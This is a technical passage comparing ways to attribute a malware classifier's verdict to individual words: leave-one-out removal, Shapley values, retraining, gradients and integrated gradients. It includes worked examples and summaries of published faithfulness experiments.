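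Shapley values also depend on the baseline. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat an unknown value as equally likely to be 0 or 1. For "1 OR 1", the expected result with both values hidden is 3/4, which leaves 1/4 to explain, so each value gets 1/8. The same baseline gives each word about 0.11 when either word is enough and 0.34 when the classifier needs both. The scores now differ between the two cases, but the baseline is a poor fit for malware text because a report with every word hidden would contain, on average, 25,000 of the 50,000 vocabulary words.

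The main practical obstacle is the number of predictions required. An exact calculation needs one for every subset of the words, and for 1,500 words the number of subsets has 452 digits. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore sample random orders. One order takes about 1,500 predictions and gives one measurement per word. With 100 orders per report, the collection would need 1.5 billion predictions and about 42 hours, compared with 25 minutes for single removals. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) gives 1,000 queries per input as typical for sampling methods, which is too few to add every word of a 1,500-word report even once.

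Verdinelli and Wasserman reject the idea that Shapley values solve the correlation problem. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) makes the same objection. In one of their examples, the outcome depends on a single feature, but nine others are perfect copies of it. Each of the ten gets a tenth of the importance, so a long list of copies can make all of them look trivial. In another, a feature with no effect of its own gets a share of the credit because it is a copy of features that do have an effect. (They give this share as $\gamma^2 d^2$ for $d$ features with unit variance, of which all but one have the weight $\gamma$. That is more than the total available, and an even split gives $\gamma^2 (d-1)^2/d$.)

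These examples concern how useful a feature is for predicting the outcome, with the best possible model for each subset of features. If we instead set words to zero in a fixed classifier, a word that the classifier ignores gets a Shapley value of zero, whatever it correlates with. But each of ten copies of a feature can still get a small value if training has split the weight among them.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also question why a feature's importance should depend on models that lack most of the other features, since nearly all of these models predict badly. The same objection applies to malware reports. When words are added in random order, many of the steps add a word to a text that is missing most of its content, and the classifier has probably never seen anything similar. Removing a single word keeps the text much closer to the real report.

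### Retraining without the word

If A and B always occur together, a model retrained without A can use B instead. So the drop is zero in both examples, even where the original classifier needed both words.

Verdinelli and Wasserman show how correlation affects this measure in linear regression. The importance of feature $j$, defined as the average squared change in the prediction, is

$$\psi_j = w_j^2 \; \mathbb{E}\big[(x_j - \nu_j)^2\big] ,$$

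where $w_j$ is the feature's weight and $\nu_j$ is the best prediction of $x_j$ from the other features. The second factor measures how much of the feature the others leave unexplained. For a token that occurs in 40% of reports and has no connection to the other words, it is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. If the other words make its presence or absence 95% certain in every report, it is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. The importance falls to a fifth, although the weight is the same.

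They recommend dividing by the second factor, which leaves $w_j^2$. This is exact only for linear models. If other words predict the token perfectly, the result is zero divided by zero, and they think nobody can estimate the token's importance from the data in that case. This fits Zou and Hastie's result, since splits of the weight that make identical predictions fit the data equally well.

Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature ranked high in importance when they shuffled its values and kept the same model, but low when they trained a new model on the shuffled data. The original forest used temperature, but a new forest could apparently get most of the same information from the other features.

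Retraining is therefore more useful to a developer deciding which words to collect than to an analyst checking a classifier already in use. It is also slow. If training takes ten minutes, retraining without each of 50,000 words in turn takes 347 days. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's earlier version of Shapley values retrained the model for every subset of features, which is feasible only with very few features.

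Retraining once on a smaller vocabulary takes much less computation. In scikit-learn's tumour example, keeping one feature from each cluster and training a new forest gave 97% accuracy. The developer of a malware classifier could reduce the vocabulary in the same way, which would make single removals easier to interpret. But redundant words are useful when a report is incomplete. If a sandbox fails to record the one word the developer kept from a group, or writes it differently, the new classifier has no other word from that group to use.

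## How gradient methods score the same words

Gradient methods score a word by how steeply the classifier's output changes when the word's input value changes slightly. These scores match those from removing the word on the simplest models, but on a neural network a word can have a gradient close to zero even when removing it greatly lowers the classifier's output.

### Three ways to use a slope

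Write $F$ for the output, which can be the score or the logit. The plain gradient of token $j$ is the slope of the output with respect to the token's input value:

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_j} .$$

Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the input value:

$$x_j \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_j} .$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe this product as an estimate of how the output would change if the input became zero. For a word-presence vector, the product equals the slope for each word in the report and zero for every absent word.

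Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha .$$

If the baseline is an empty report, every word in the actual report has the value 0.3 when $\alpha$ is 0.3. The words' attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total each time.

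### One score for an embedded word

A model like Neurlux has no single input value for a word. It turns each occurrence into an embedding of 256 numbers, so each occurrence has 256 slopes. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to combine them. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, 2 and −1, and that their slopes are 0.3 and 0.4:

| Way of combining | Calculation | Result |
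|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sum of the slopes | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Length of the slope vector (L2 norm) | √(0.3² + 0.4²) | 0.5 |

The dot product is gradient times input for the whole word, and it estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros. *ABLE* (2026) uses it to compare language models, partly because it is fast. The L2 norm is never negative, so it can't separate evidence of malware from evidence that a program is benign. The sum of the slopes can be positive or negative, but it ignores the values in the embedding, so it has no clear connection to removing the word.

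For integrated gradients, the analyst sums the attributions of all the numbers in a word's embedding. If a word occurs ten times, the sum of its ten dot products estimates the effect of removing every occurrence.

### Why the methods agree on a linear logit

Take the logit of a logistic regression, $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, with a baseline of zero. For any token $j$:

- Removing the token takes $w_j x_j$ out of the sum and leaves everything else unchanged, so the drop is $w_j x_j$.
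- The slope is $w_j$ everywhere, so gradient times input is $w_j x_j$.
- The average of a constant slope is the same slope, so integrated gradients also gives $w_j x_j$.
- Adding the token to any set of other words raises the logit by $w_j x_j$, so its Shapley value is $w_j x_j$ too.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for removal, gradient times input, integrated gradients and two related methods, and also prove that this kind of agreement requires a linear model. Their sensitivity-n test checks whether, for every group of $n$ inputs, the attributions add up to the drop in the model's output when the whole group is removed. Removal always passes for groups of one, and integrated gradients always passes for the group of all inputs. The methods pass for every group size only if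 the model behaves linearly, because one number per word cannot represent the effects of combinations.

Some neural networks are nearly linear. Ancona and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer to classify film reviews, and all the methods gave equivalent results on it. The network matched the 87.3% accuracy of an LSTM trained on the same reviews, so a nearly linear classifier can still perform well.

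The proof applies only when removing one word doesn't change the other inputs. In the earlier TF-IDF example, gradient times input on the logit gives "temp" a score of 0.6, which matches the score from removal without rescaling. With rescaling, removal gives −0.4.

### What the sigmoid changes

The slope of the score $p$ in a logistic regression is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = w_j\, p(1-p) .$$

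The factor $p(1-p)$ depends on all the words in the report. It is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 0 or 1. The methods account for this change in steepness differently, so their results no longer match.

Report 1 from the earlier example contains the words A, B and C, which have weights of 2, 2 and 1, and the constant is −2. An empty report scores 0.119 and report 1 scores 0.953, a difference of 0.833.

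| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four, on the logit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient times input, on the score | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.226 |
| Removal, on the score | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.072 | 0.515 |
| Integrated gradients, on the score | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| Shapley value, on the score | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.151 | 0.833 |

Integrated gradients divides the total difference among the words in proportion to their weights. Removal and gradient times input assign smaller scores because report 1 already scores close to the maximum.

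All four methods rank the words of a single report in the same order here, because with a logistic regression each attribution grows with the word's weight. The averages over several reports can still differ between methods. In report 2, which contains only A, the score is 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, so gradient times input gives A an attribution of 0.5, although removing A lowers the score by only 0.381. Over the three reports, B's average is 0.222 with removal but 0.090 with gradient times input, barely above C's 0.075.

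Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the logit instead of the sigmoid output. In their example, a model adds two inputs and applies the sigmoid, and the baseline score is 0.5. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the first gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, although neither has become weaker evidence. On the logit, an input of 100 gets a contribution of 100 in both cases.

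With several classes, a word can have a nonzero attribution for a logit without affecting the probabilities. For example, if a word raises the logits of all six malware families in DeepSign by 1, its attribution for each logit is 1, but the probabilities don't change. Shrikumar and colleagues correct this by subtracting the word's average weight across the classes from its weight for each class, which leaves zero in this example.

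### Gradient times input as an estimate of the drop

Ancona and colleagues show that removal can also be written with slopes:

$$F(x) - F(x_{j\to 0}) = x_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{x_j \to \alpha x_j} d\alpha .$$

In the integral, one word goes to zero while the others stay in place. Removal therefore measures the average slope as one word disappears, while integrated gradients averages the slope as all the words disappear together. Gradient times input uses only the slope at the actual report, so it is accurate if the slope stays about the same along the way.

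The estimate failed badly for the word with a weight of 8 in the earlier report with a logit of 6. Call the word A and suppose it is the only one in the report, so that the score is $\sigma(8A-2)$:

| Value of A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Score | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| Slope of the score | 0.020 | 0.141 | 0.840 | 2.000 | 0.840 |

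Gradient times input gives 0.02, the slope at the left end of the table, while removal gives 0.88. Integrated gradients also gives 0.88, because A is the only word and the two paths are the same. Averaging the slope at 20 points gives 0.857, but using four points gives only 0.750, so the number of points matters when the slope changes this quickly.

For a word with an input value of 1, the error in the estimate begins with the curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes:

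$$F(x) - F(x_{j\to 0}) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} - \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_j^2} + \dots$$

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the same kind of error when researchers replace internal components of a language model. They divide half the curvature by the gradient estimate, ignoring the signs, and consider the estimate unreliable when the ratio is near 1. For A, the ratio is about 4. Adding the curvature term improves the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.10. They also propose correcting the estimate in several smaller steps, and five steps bring it to 0.92.

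For a single word, these corrections are hardly worthwhile. Five steps take five forward and ten backward passes, whereas removing the word gives the exact drop with one forward pass. A check limited to the part of the network where the word enters needs less computation but would probably fail. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, with almost no correlation between the two.

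The gradient estimate can be much more accurate than it is for $\sigma(8A-2)$. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) gradually reduced the internal representation of individual tokens in a small language model, and the median effect stayed within about 10% of the gradient's prediction. But the test covered only eight pieces of mathematical reasoning and changed one layer at a time, and the estimates for individual tokens could still have large errors.

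An analyst could correct the gradient's estimate of a word's average drop across reports with a few real removals. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task. When the task was completing factual statements, adding the average error from a few measured prompts reduced the error in the components' average effects by 75% to 79%. With malware, the analyst should pick the reports for this correction at random, because the error depends on how close each report's score is to 0 or 1.

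### When either of two words is enough

Using the logit doesn't help if the output flattens inside the network. Take

$$f = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - A - B) ,$$

which is 1 if the report contains A, B or both, and 0 if it contains neither. With both words present, each drop is 0, as in the earlier example where either word was enough. The gradient is also 0, because $A + B$ is 2 and the function is flat wherever this sum is above 1.

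Integrated gradients follows a path on which A and B rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for each word is 1 until both reach 0.5, and 0 after that. Each word gets the average slope, 0.5, so the two scores add up to the full difference of 1.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network like this to argue that both removal and gradients fail when the output is saturated, meaning that more evidence no longer changes it. The objection is fair if the goal is to divide the credit for the output, but a drop of zero after removing A correctly shows that the verdict doesn't depend on A alone.

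Like Shapley values, integrated gradients loses that information. The function $\max(0, A + B - 1)$ is 1 only if both words are present:

| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ancona and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an image of a handwritten zero. Removing pixels in order of their individual effects changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the ranking from integrated gradients changed it more. They conclude that removing one input at a time better describes each input in isolation, while integrated gradients better captures the effect of several inputs together.

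Gradient times input doesn't always agree with removal on such functions. If a report contains A but not B, removing A lowers $f$ from 1 to 0. But the input is at the corner where the function stops rising, so the slope is undefined. Common neural-network software sets the slope to zero there, so gradient times input gives A a score of zero even though A is the only evidence in the report.

Flattening can also hide a word's effect from single-token ablation if the classifier takes word counts as input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which is flat above $x = 1$, and evaluate it at $x = 2$. Potts (2022) ran this example in a course notebook and got 0 from gradient times input and 1 from integrated gradients. If $x$ counts the occurrences of a word, removing both occurrences lowers the output by 1, but removing only one leaves it unchanged.

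### Fractions of a word

A gradient measures how the classifier's score changes when a word's value falls slightly, say from 1 to 0.999. No real report matches that input, because a word such as "RegSetValueExW" is either present or absent. Integrated gradients relies on inputs even further from real reports, such as one in which every word has a value of 0.3.

Training on ones and zeros doesn't directly control how a network behaves between them. For example, a classifier that computes $AB$ and one that computes $A^2B$ give the same output for every possible report, because 1² is 1 and 0² is 0. If both words are present, removing either one lowers the output of both classifiers by 1. But gradient times input scores A and B at 1 each in $AB$, and at 2 and 1 in $A^2B$. Integrated gradients scores them at 0.5 each in $AB$, and at 0.67 and 0.33 in $A^2B$.

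Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give the same result for two networks that have the same output for every input. Gradients pass this test, but "every input" includes those where a word's value is between 0 and 1. $AB$ and $A^2B$ are equal when $A$ and $B$ are 0 or 1, but their gradients differ. An analyst whose classifier only reads zeros and ones could reasonably want the same explanation for both, which removal and Shapley values provide.

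Fractional values are less artificial with embeddings, because embeddings are already lists of continuous numbers. Still, most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any word.

### Words that aren't in the report

The plain gradient also scores words that don't occur in the report. In report 1, the absent token D has a slope of −0.045, as large as the slope of C but with the opposite sign. This slope estimates how the classifier's score would change if D were present, but it doesn't measure what D contributed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 1,500 of them in the report, 48,500 slopes belong to absent words.

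In *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018) used gradients to explain Drebin, a system that uses ones and zeros to record whether an Android app has features such as permissions, function calls and network addresses. The plain gradient highlighted many features that an app didn't have, so they multiplied it by the input. They then divided each app's attributions by the sum of their absolute values and averaged the results over benign or malicious apps to get global feature rankings.

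This is a gradient-based counterpart of the average drop, but it counts an absent feature as zero in the average, which favours common features. It also divides each attribution by the app's total to give a share. In a logistic regression, the division cancels the factor $p(1-p)$, so the score and the logit give the same shares.

In one benign app that a linear classifier wrongly flagged, the permission to send text messages received 27% of the total. About 54% of the malware in the collection had this permission, compared with 3% of the benign apps. Because the classifier was linear, removing features one at a time and converting the drops in its raw output into shares would have given the same figure.

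Neither removal nor gradient times input gives credit to a missing word, even if the classifier treats its absence as evidence. Integrated gradients can give a missing word credit with a different baseline.

### How the baseline affects integrated gradients

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) considers the average input a reasonable baseline for linear models. If a word with a weight of 2 occurs in 40% of reports, its attribution on the logit with this baseline is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2 when it is present and 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8 when it is absent. The word's absence therefore counts as evidence that the program is benign.

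The same choice can make a present word look unimportant. If A occurs in half of all reports, its average baseline is 0.5, and A's attribution in $\sigma(8A-2)$ falls from 0.88 to 0.12. It falls only because the report's score is now compared with 0.881 instead of 0.119. For word-presence vectors, an all-zero baseline is easier to interpret because it represents an actual empty report.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no information and gives an output near zero. For text, they use zero embeddings. They acknowledge that these aren't valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit. In a malware classifier, an output near zero means "almost certainly benign" if it is a score, but "undecided" if it is a logit.

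*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the mask and padding tokens as baselines for a language model. With 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. With a single token, it was about 1.4 for both, so even masks aren't neutral at every length. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) also argues for masks, but on the grounds that the padding embedding is untrained and could lie close to a meaningful word by chance. The 2024 paper instead suggests that training may have altered the padding embedding. An analyst can compare the outputs for both baselines without settling this disagreement.

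*Sequential Integrated Gradients* moves each word in turn from the mask embedding to its own embedding while keeping the rest of the text fixed. By completeness, the attributions across the word's embedding dimensions add up to the drop in the model's score when the word is masked. An analyst who needs only one total per word can get the same total without gradients by replacing the word with the mask and rerunning the model once.

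### What access each method needs

Removal needs only the classifier's outputs, while all three gradient methods need its internal parameters. If a service accepts only text, an analyst can't even estimate the gradients by making small changes to the input, because they can't submit a fraction of a word.

A random forest has no useful gradients, so Melis and colleagues trained a smooth substitute model on the forest's verdicts and computed gradients on the substitute. The substitute agreed with the forest on more than 99% of test apps. This method needs only the original classifier's outputs, so it would also work for a remote service that allows enough queries. But the gradients explain the substitute, which can reach the same verdicts as the original using different words. Removing the substitute's top-ranked words from real reports and scoring the edited reports with the original classifier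 would show whether the original relies on those words too.

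## Experiments comparing removal and gradient scores

Removing a word and measuring a gradient can give very different scores on a neural network, so researchers have tested which method is more faithful, meaning which better reflects what the model uses. This is hard to test because nobody has a list of the words a trained network relies on. Some researchers remove the top-ranked words and measure how the model's score changes, while others plant words whose role they already know. The experiments below evaluate explanations of single inputs, so they are more informative about the single-document drop than about the average drop.

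### Tests on security classifiers

Warnecke and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four neural networks from computer security. Three of the networks detect malware. Drebin+ reads ones and zeros that record an Android app's features, Mimicus+ does the same with 135 features of PDF documents, and DAMD reads an Android app's instructions in order. The fourth, VulDeePecker, finds security flaws in short pieces of source code.

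For each input, the experiments removed the features that a method ranked highest and recorded the probability that the network still gave to its original verdict. Removal meant setting features to zero on Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replacing instructions with no-ops on DAMD, and using zero embeddings on VulDeePecker. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better.

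| Method | Drebin+ | DAMD | Mimicus+ | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.206 | 0.574 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.474 | 0.504 | 0.213 | 0.625 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.858 | 0.213 | 0.856 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.919 | 0.257 | 0.571 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.983 | 0.405 | 0.764 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.565 | 0.869 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. LEMNA is a method similar to LIME, designed for security applications.

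Warnecke and colleagues did not test leave-one-out. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA also alter the input, but they change random groups of features and fit a simple model to the results. Warnecke and colleagues attribute the advantage of the first three methods to their access to the network's internal parameters. That is plausible, but random sampling could also explain part of the gap. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered copies of each input, and a Drebin+ input has thousands of features. An estimate from so few copies can easily rank a feature wrongly, whereas leave-one-out measures the exact effect of removing each feature.

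The three sampling methods also ranked features differently from one run to the next. On Drebin+, the ten highest-ranked features overlapped between runs by an average of 48% for LIME and 26% for SHAP. On DAMD, the top 50 features overlapped by 4% at most. Leave-one-out doesn't vary between runs as long as the classifier always gives the same input the same score, because it removes the same tokens every time.

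On an ordinary processor, explaining one Drebin+ input took 0.008 seconds with gradients, 0.11 with integrated gradients, 0.031 with LIME, 4.6 with LEMNA and 9.1 with SHAP. The times for the last three, which are sampling methods, exclude creating the altered copies and classifying them, so they don't show that LIME is faster than integrated gradients. Leave-one-out consists almost entirely of those two steps, so its running time can't be estimated from these figures. On Mimicus+ it would take little compute, with at most 136 predictions per document.

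Zeroing features seldom made a classifier label a benign sample malicious. Warnecke and colleagues' explanation is that a few features make an app look malicious while many make it look benign, so removing some of the benign ones changes little. The sampling methods have trouble with such samples because they need some of the altered copies to get the opposite verdict. The researchers found that 5% of the copies can be enough, but only 31% of the benign apps in the Drebin+ data reached that level. For one benign app, SHAP returned only zeros.

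Leave-one-out measures the drop in the score, or in the logit if the score is already close to zero, so it works even when the verdict doesn't change.

Warnecke and colleagues suggest that analysts without access to a network's parameters train a substitute on its predictions, as Melis and colleagues did for a random forest. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation to the original network and to several substitutes, and the ten highest-ranked features overlapped by about 70% on Drebin+ and 55% on Mimicus+. They consider using a substitute a good alternative to black-box methods. But the overlap only measures how well a substitute reproduces one method's answer, which might itself be wrong. Leave-one-out queries the original network, so it avoids the error that a substitute adds.

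In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) compared occlusion, the closest relative of leave-one-out in these security tests, with seven other methods on a PDF malware classifier that uses the same 135 features as Mimicus+. They name three features as key signs of a malicious file: "count_js" and "count_javascript", which count JavaScript elements, and "pos_eof_min", which concerns the position of the end-of-file marker. None of the three was in occlusion's top ten, which included page counts and the time zone of the creation date.

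Bhusal and colleagues conclude that most methods captured the key features and occlusion did not. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the top ten from integrated gradients contained only one of those features, "pos_eof_min". Only the plain gradient and LIME listed both JavaScript counts. Occlusion may have missed them because the two counts record nearly the same thing, so changing one leaves the other in place. Or this network may have relied on the creation date, in which case occlusion described it correctly.

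Occlusion did better on a second network, which detects unusual sequences of events in system logs. For one such sequence, occlusion, integrated gradients and LIME all gave the most weight to the same type of event. A security expert agreed with that choice and objected to the event that the plain gradient and gradient times input ranked first.

Bhusal and colleagues also measured faithfulness as the correlation between a method's attributions and the drops in probability after changing the features. For six of the eight methods, the averages were 0.777 for integrated gradients, 0.676 for occlusion, 0.668 for gradient times input, 0.217 for LIME, 0.171 for SHAP and 0.105 for the plain gradient. Occlusion, which alters the input, came third overall and far ahead of the plain gradient, so these figures don't support their claim that gradient-based methods consistently outperformed methods that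 alter the input.

### How closely the rankings agree

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared leave-one-out with gradients while testing whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They used bidirectional LSTMs with attention on film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and several other kinds of text. For leave-one-out, they deleted each word and measured the size of the change in the predicted probabilities. For the gradient, they took the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to the word's entry in its one-hot encoding. That derivative equals the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding, so the score was in effect the absolute value of gradient times input.

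They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Leave-one-out agreed with gradients better than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, and gradients agreed with leave-one-out better than with attention, by about 0.25. Since the average agreement with attention was about 0.3 in both cases, $\tau$ between gradients and leave-one-out must have been roughly 0.5 to 0.6, which means the two methods put 75% to 80% of word pairs in the same order.

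This figure is hard to apply to the top of a ranked list. Most words in a long document have almost no effect, so their order is close to random with either method, but $\tau$ counts those pairs as much as pairs of important words. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradient but let them change when they deleted a word.

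Agreement between removal and gradient scores doesn't show that either method is right. For example, both can give redundant words a score of zero. Jain and Wallace say that neither measure is sufficient to interpret a neural network.

### Grading a removal method by removal

In most tests of faithfulness, researchers remove the top-ranked words and measure the effect, as Warnecke and colleagues did. This is circular if the method under test also removes words. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) warn in *Robust Infidelity* that changing features one at a time and correlating the effects with a ranking is much like an explanation method, so researchers may only be validating one explanation with another. Pham and colleagues set aside two of their six metrics for a similar reason.

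Leave-one-out gets a perfect correlation by definition on any test that removes one word at a time and uses the same replacement. Occlusion scored only 0.676 in Bhusal and colleagues' test, so that test must have changed the features differently, perhaps several at once.

In a test that removes words cumulatively, leave-one-out is guaranteed to do best only on the first removal. Suppose an empty report scores 0.05, adding word A, word B or both raises the score by 0.85 in total, and adding word C raises it by another 0.05. A report with all three words scores 0.95. Removing only C lowers that score by 0.05, while removing only A or only B leaves it unchanged, so leave-one-out ranks C first. Shapley values give A and B 0.425 each and rank C last.

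| Order of removal | Score after one word | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B (leave-one-out) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| A, B, C (Shapley values) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Leave-one-out does better after one removal but much worse after two. The area under the curve combines results from many removal steps, so it can favour methods that divide credit among redundant features. This metric suits an analyst who wants a list of all the evidence, but it is a poor test of the effect of removing one word.

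Removal methods don't always score best on removal tests. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), compared occlusion with gradients and other methods. According to Crothers and colleagues, it found that gradient-based methods were best at identifying the words whose removal most hurt a Transformer's performance, and that they also agreed best with human judgements.

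Crothers and colleagues mainly object to using removal tests to compare models. They ranked words by integrated gradients and replaced them one after another with the unknown token until the classification changed. A model's fidelity score was higher when this took fewer words. On Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, a BERT classifier and a RoBERTa classifier had similar F1 scores (90.3 and 90.7) but fidelity scores of 30.4 and 11.8. RoBERTa's classification never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

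About 91% of the comments were not toxic, and removing words from an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa therefore got a low score for correctly classifying these comments as non-toxic after words were removed. A malware classifier could get a low score for the same reason on benign reports, which should still look benign with some of their words missing.

Masking words until the verdict changes also resembles an attack on the model, in which small edits change the verdict but not the correct answer. Crothers and colleagues show this with a news story about a recall vote in Venezuela. Replacing "vote" with "election" changed the predicted category from world news to business, and so did masking "vote", although the story's subject had not changed. A model that resists such changes does worse on the masking test. A malicious program likewise stays malicious whatever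 an analyst deletes from its report, so a steep fall in the score may show both that the ranking is faithful and that the classifier depends on too few signs.

Heavily masked texts can also produce erratic results. One positive film review mentioned "beautiful images and solemn words". When Crothers and colleagues masked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the probability of a positive verdict fell from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking two more words raised it to 94.8%. In reviews averaging 12 tokens, masking two words was enough to move the model's internal representation far from those of the training texts.

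Despite these problems, Crothers and colleagues accept removal tests for comparing explanations of the same model, which is how Warnecke and colleagues used them.

### Planted words

Planting words in the training data avoids the circularity because the researchers know in advance which words matter. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented words to copies of some texts and relabelled them according to one of three rules. Under the simplest rule, a single word decides the label. Under the second, that word decides the label only if another planted word is also present. Under the third, the order of two planted words decides the label.

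In one experiment, researchers trained LSTM and BERT classifiers on a mix of original and altered texts. To check that the models had learned the rules linking the planted words to labels, the researchers tested them on texts in which those words determined every label. The models classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while models trained only on the original texts were expected to do no better than chance.

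The table gives the precision on IMDB film reviews, which average about 200 words. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that were planted, counting only the top word for the first rule and the top two for the others.

| Method | Model | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
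| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | BERT | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The L2 norm worked very well on BERT but found only about half of the planted pairs on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer, make its gradients less noisy. With the word-in-context rule on BERT, a reader had to go down an average of 2 places in the gradient ranking to find both words, compared with 97 in LIME's.

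The gradient results also depended on the settings, so a claim that gradients work well or badly means little without them. The table's scores for integrated gradients on BERT use the logit and a mask baseline. With a baseline of zeros, precision for a single planted word fell from 0.99 to 0.59, the same as for gradient times input. Averaging the gradients across a word's embedding instead of taking their norm also gave poor results, with precision as low as 0.39 for the single word.

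Bastings and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out. It might do well on the two-word rules, since removing either word breaks the rule. But in about half of the film reviews, the planted label would match the review's real opinion by chance. The classifier might then predict the same label without the planted words, so removing one would lower its score only slightly. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the planted label always contradicted the original, which would avoid this problem. The methods they tested gave very similar results on that version.

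They recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model. The developer of a malware classifier could add invented tokens to copies of the training reports, train a separate model on them and see where leave-one-out ranks those tokens. Adding two interchangeable tokens would show how much redundancy lowers their rank. The developer could also average the drops over all the reports to test the ranked word list itself.

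### Rewriting words to change the verdict

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced the top-ranked words with plausible ones instead of deleting them. They masked the top 10% and had a second language model fill the gaps with words that fit the opposite label. If the prediction didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to half the text. A method counts as more faithful if it needs fewer replacements to change the prediction. Because the test doesn't delete anything, a removal method has less of a built-in advantage.

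Their comparison includes erasure, which zeroes one token at a time and is close to leave-one-out. They ran it on Gemma-2b, a small language model they had fine-tuned on each of three datasets. The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked in 200 texts per dataset, with Pythia-1.4B replacing the masked tokens.

| Method | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | News topics (AG News) |
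|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L1 norm) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Erasure came close to the gradient norm on film reviews and slightly beat it on news. Integrated gradients did no better than a random order on the short reviews, though it performed strongly on the security networks. One reason may be that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, while Warnecke and colleagues used at least 64.

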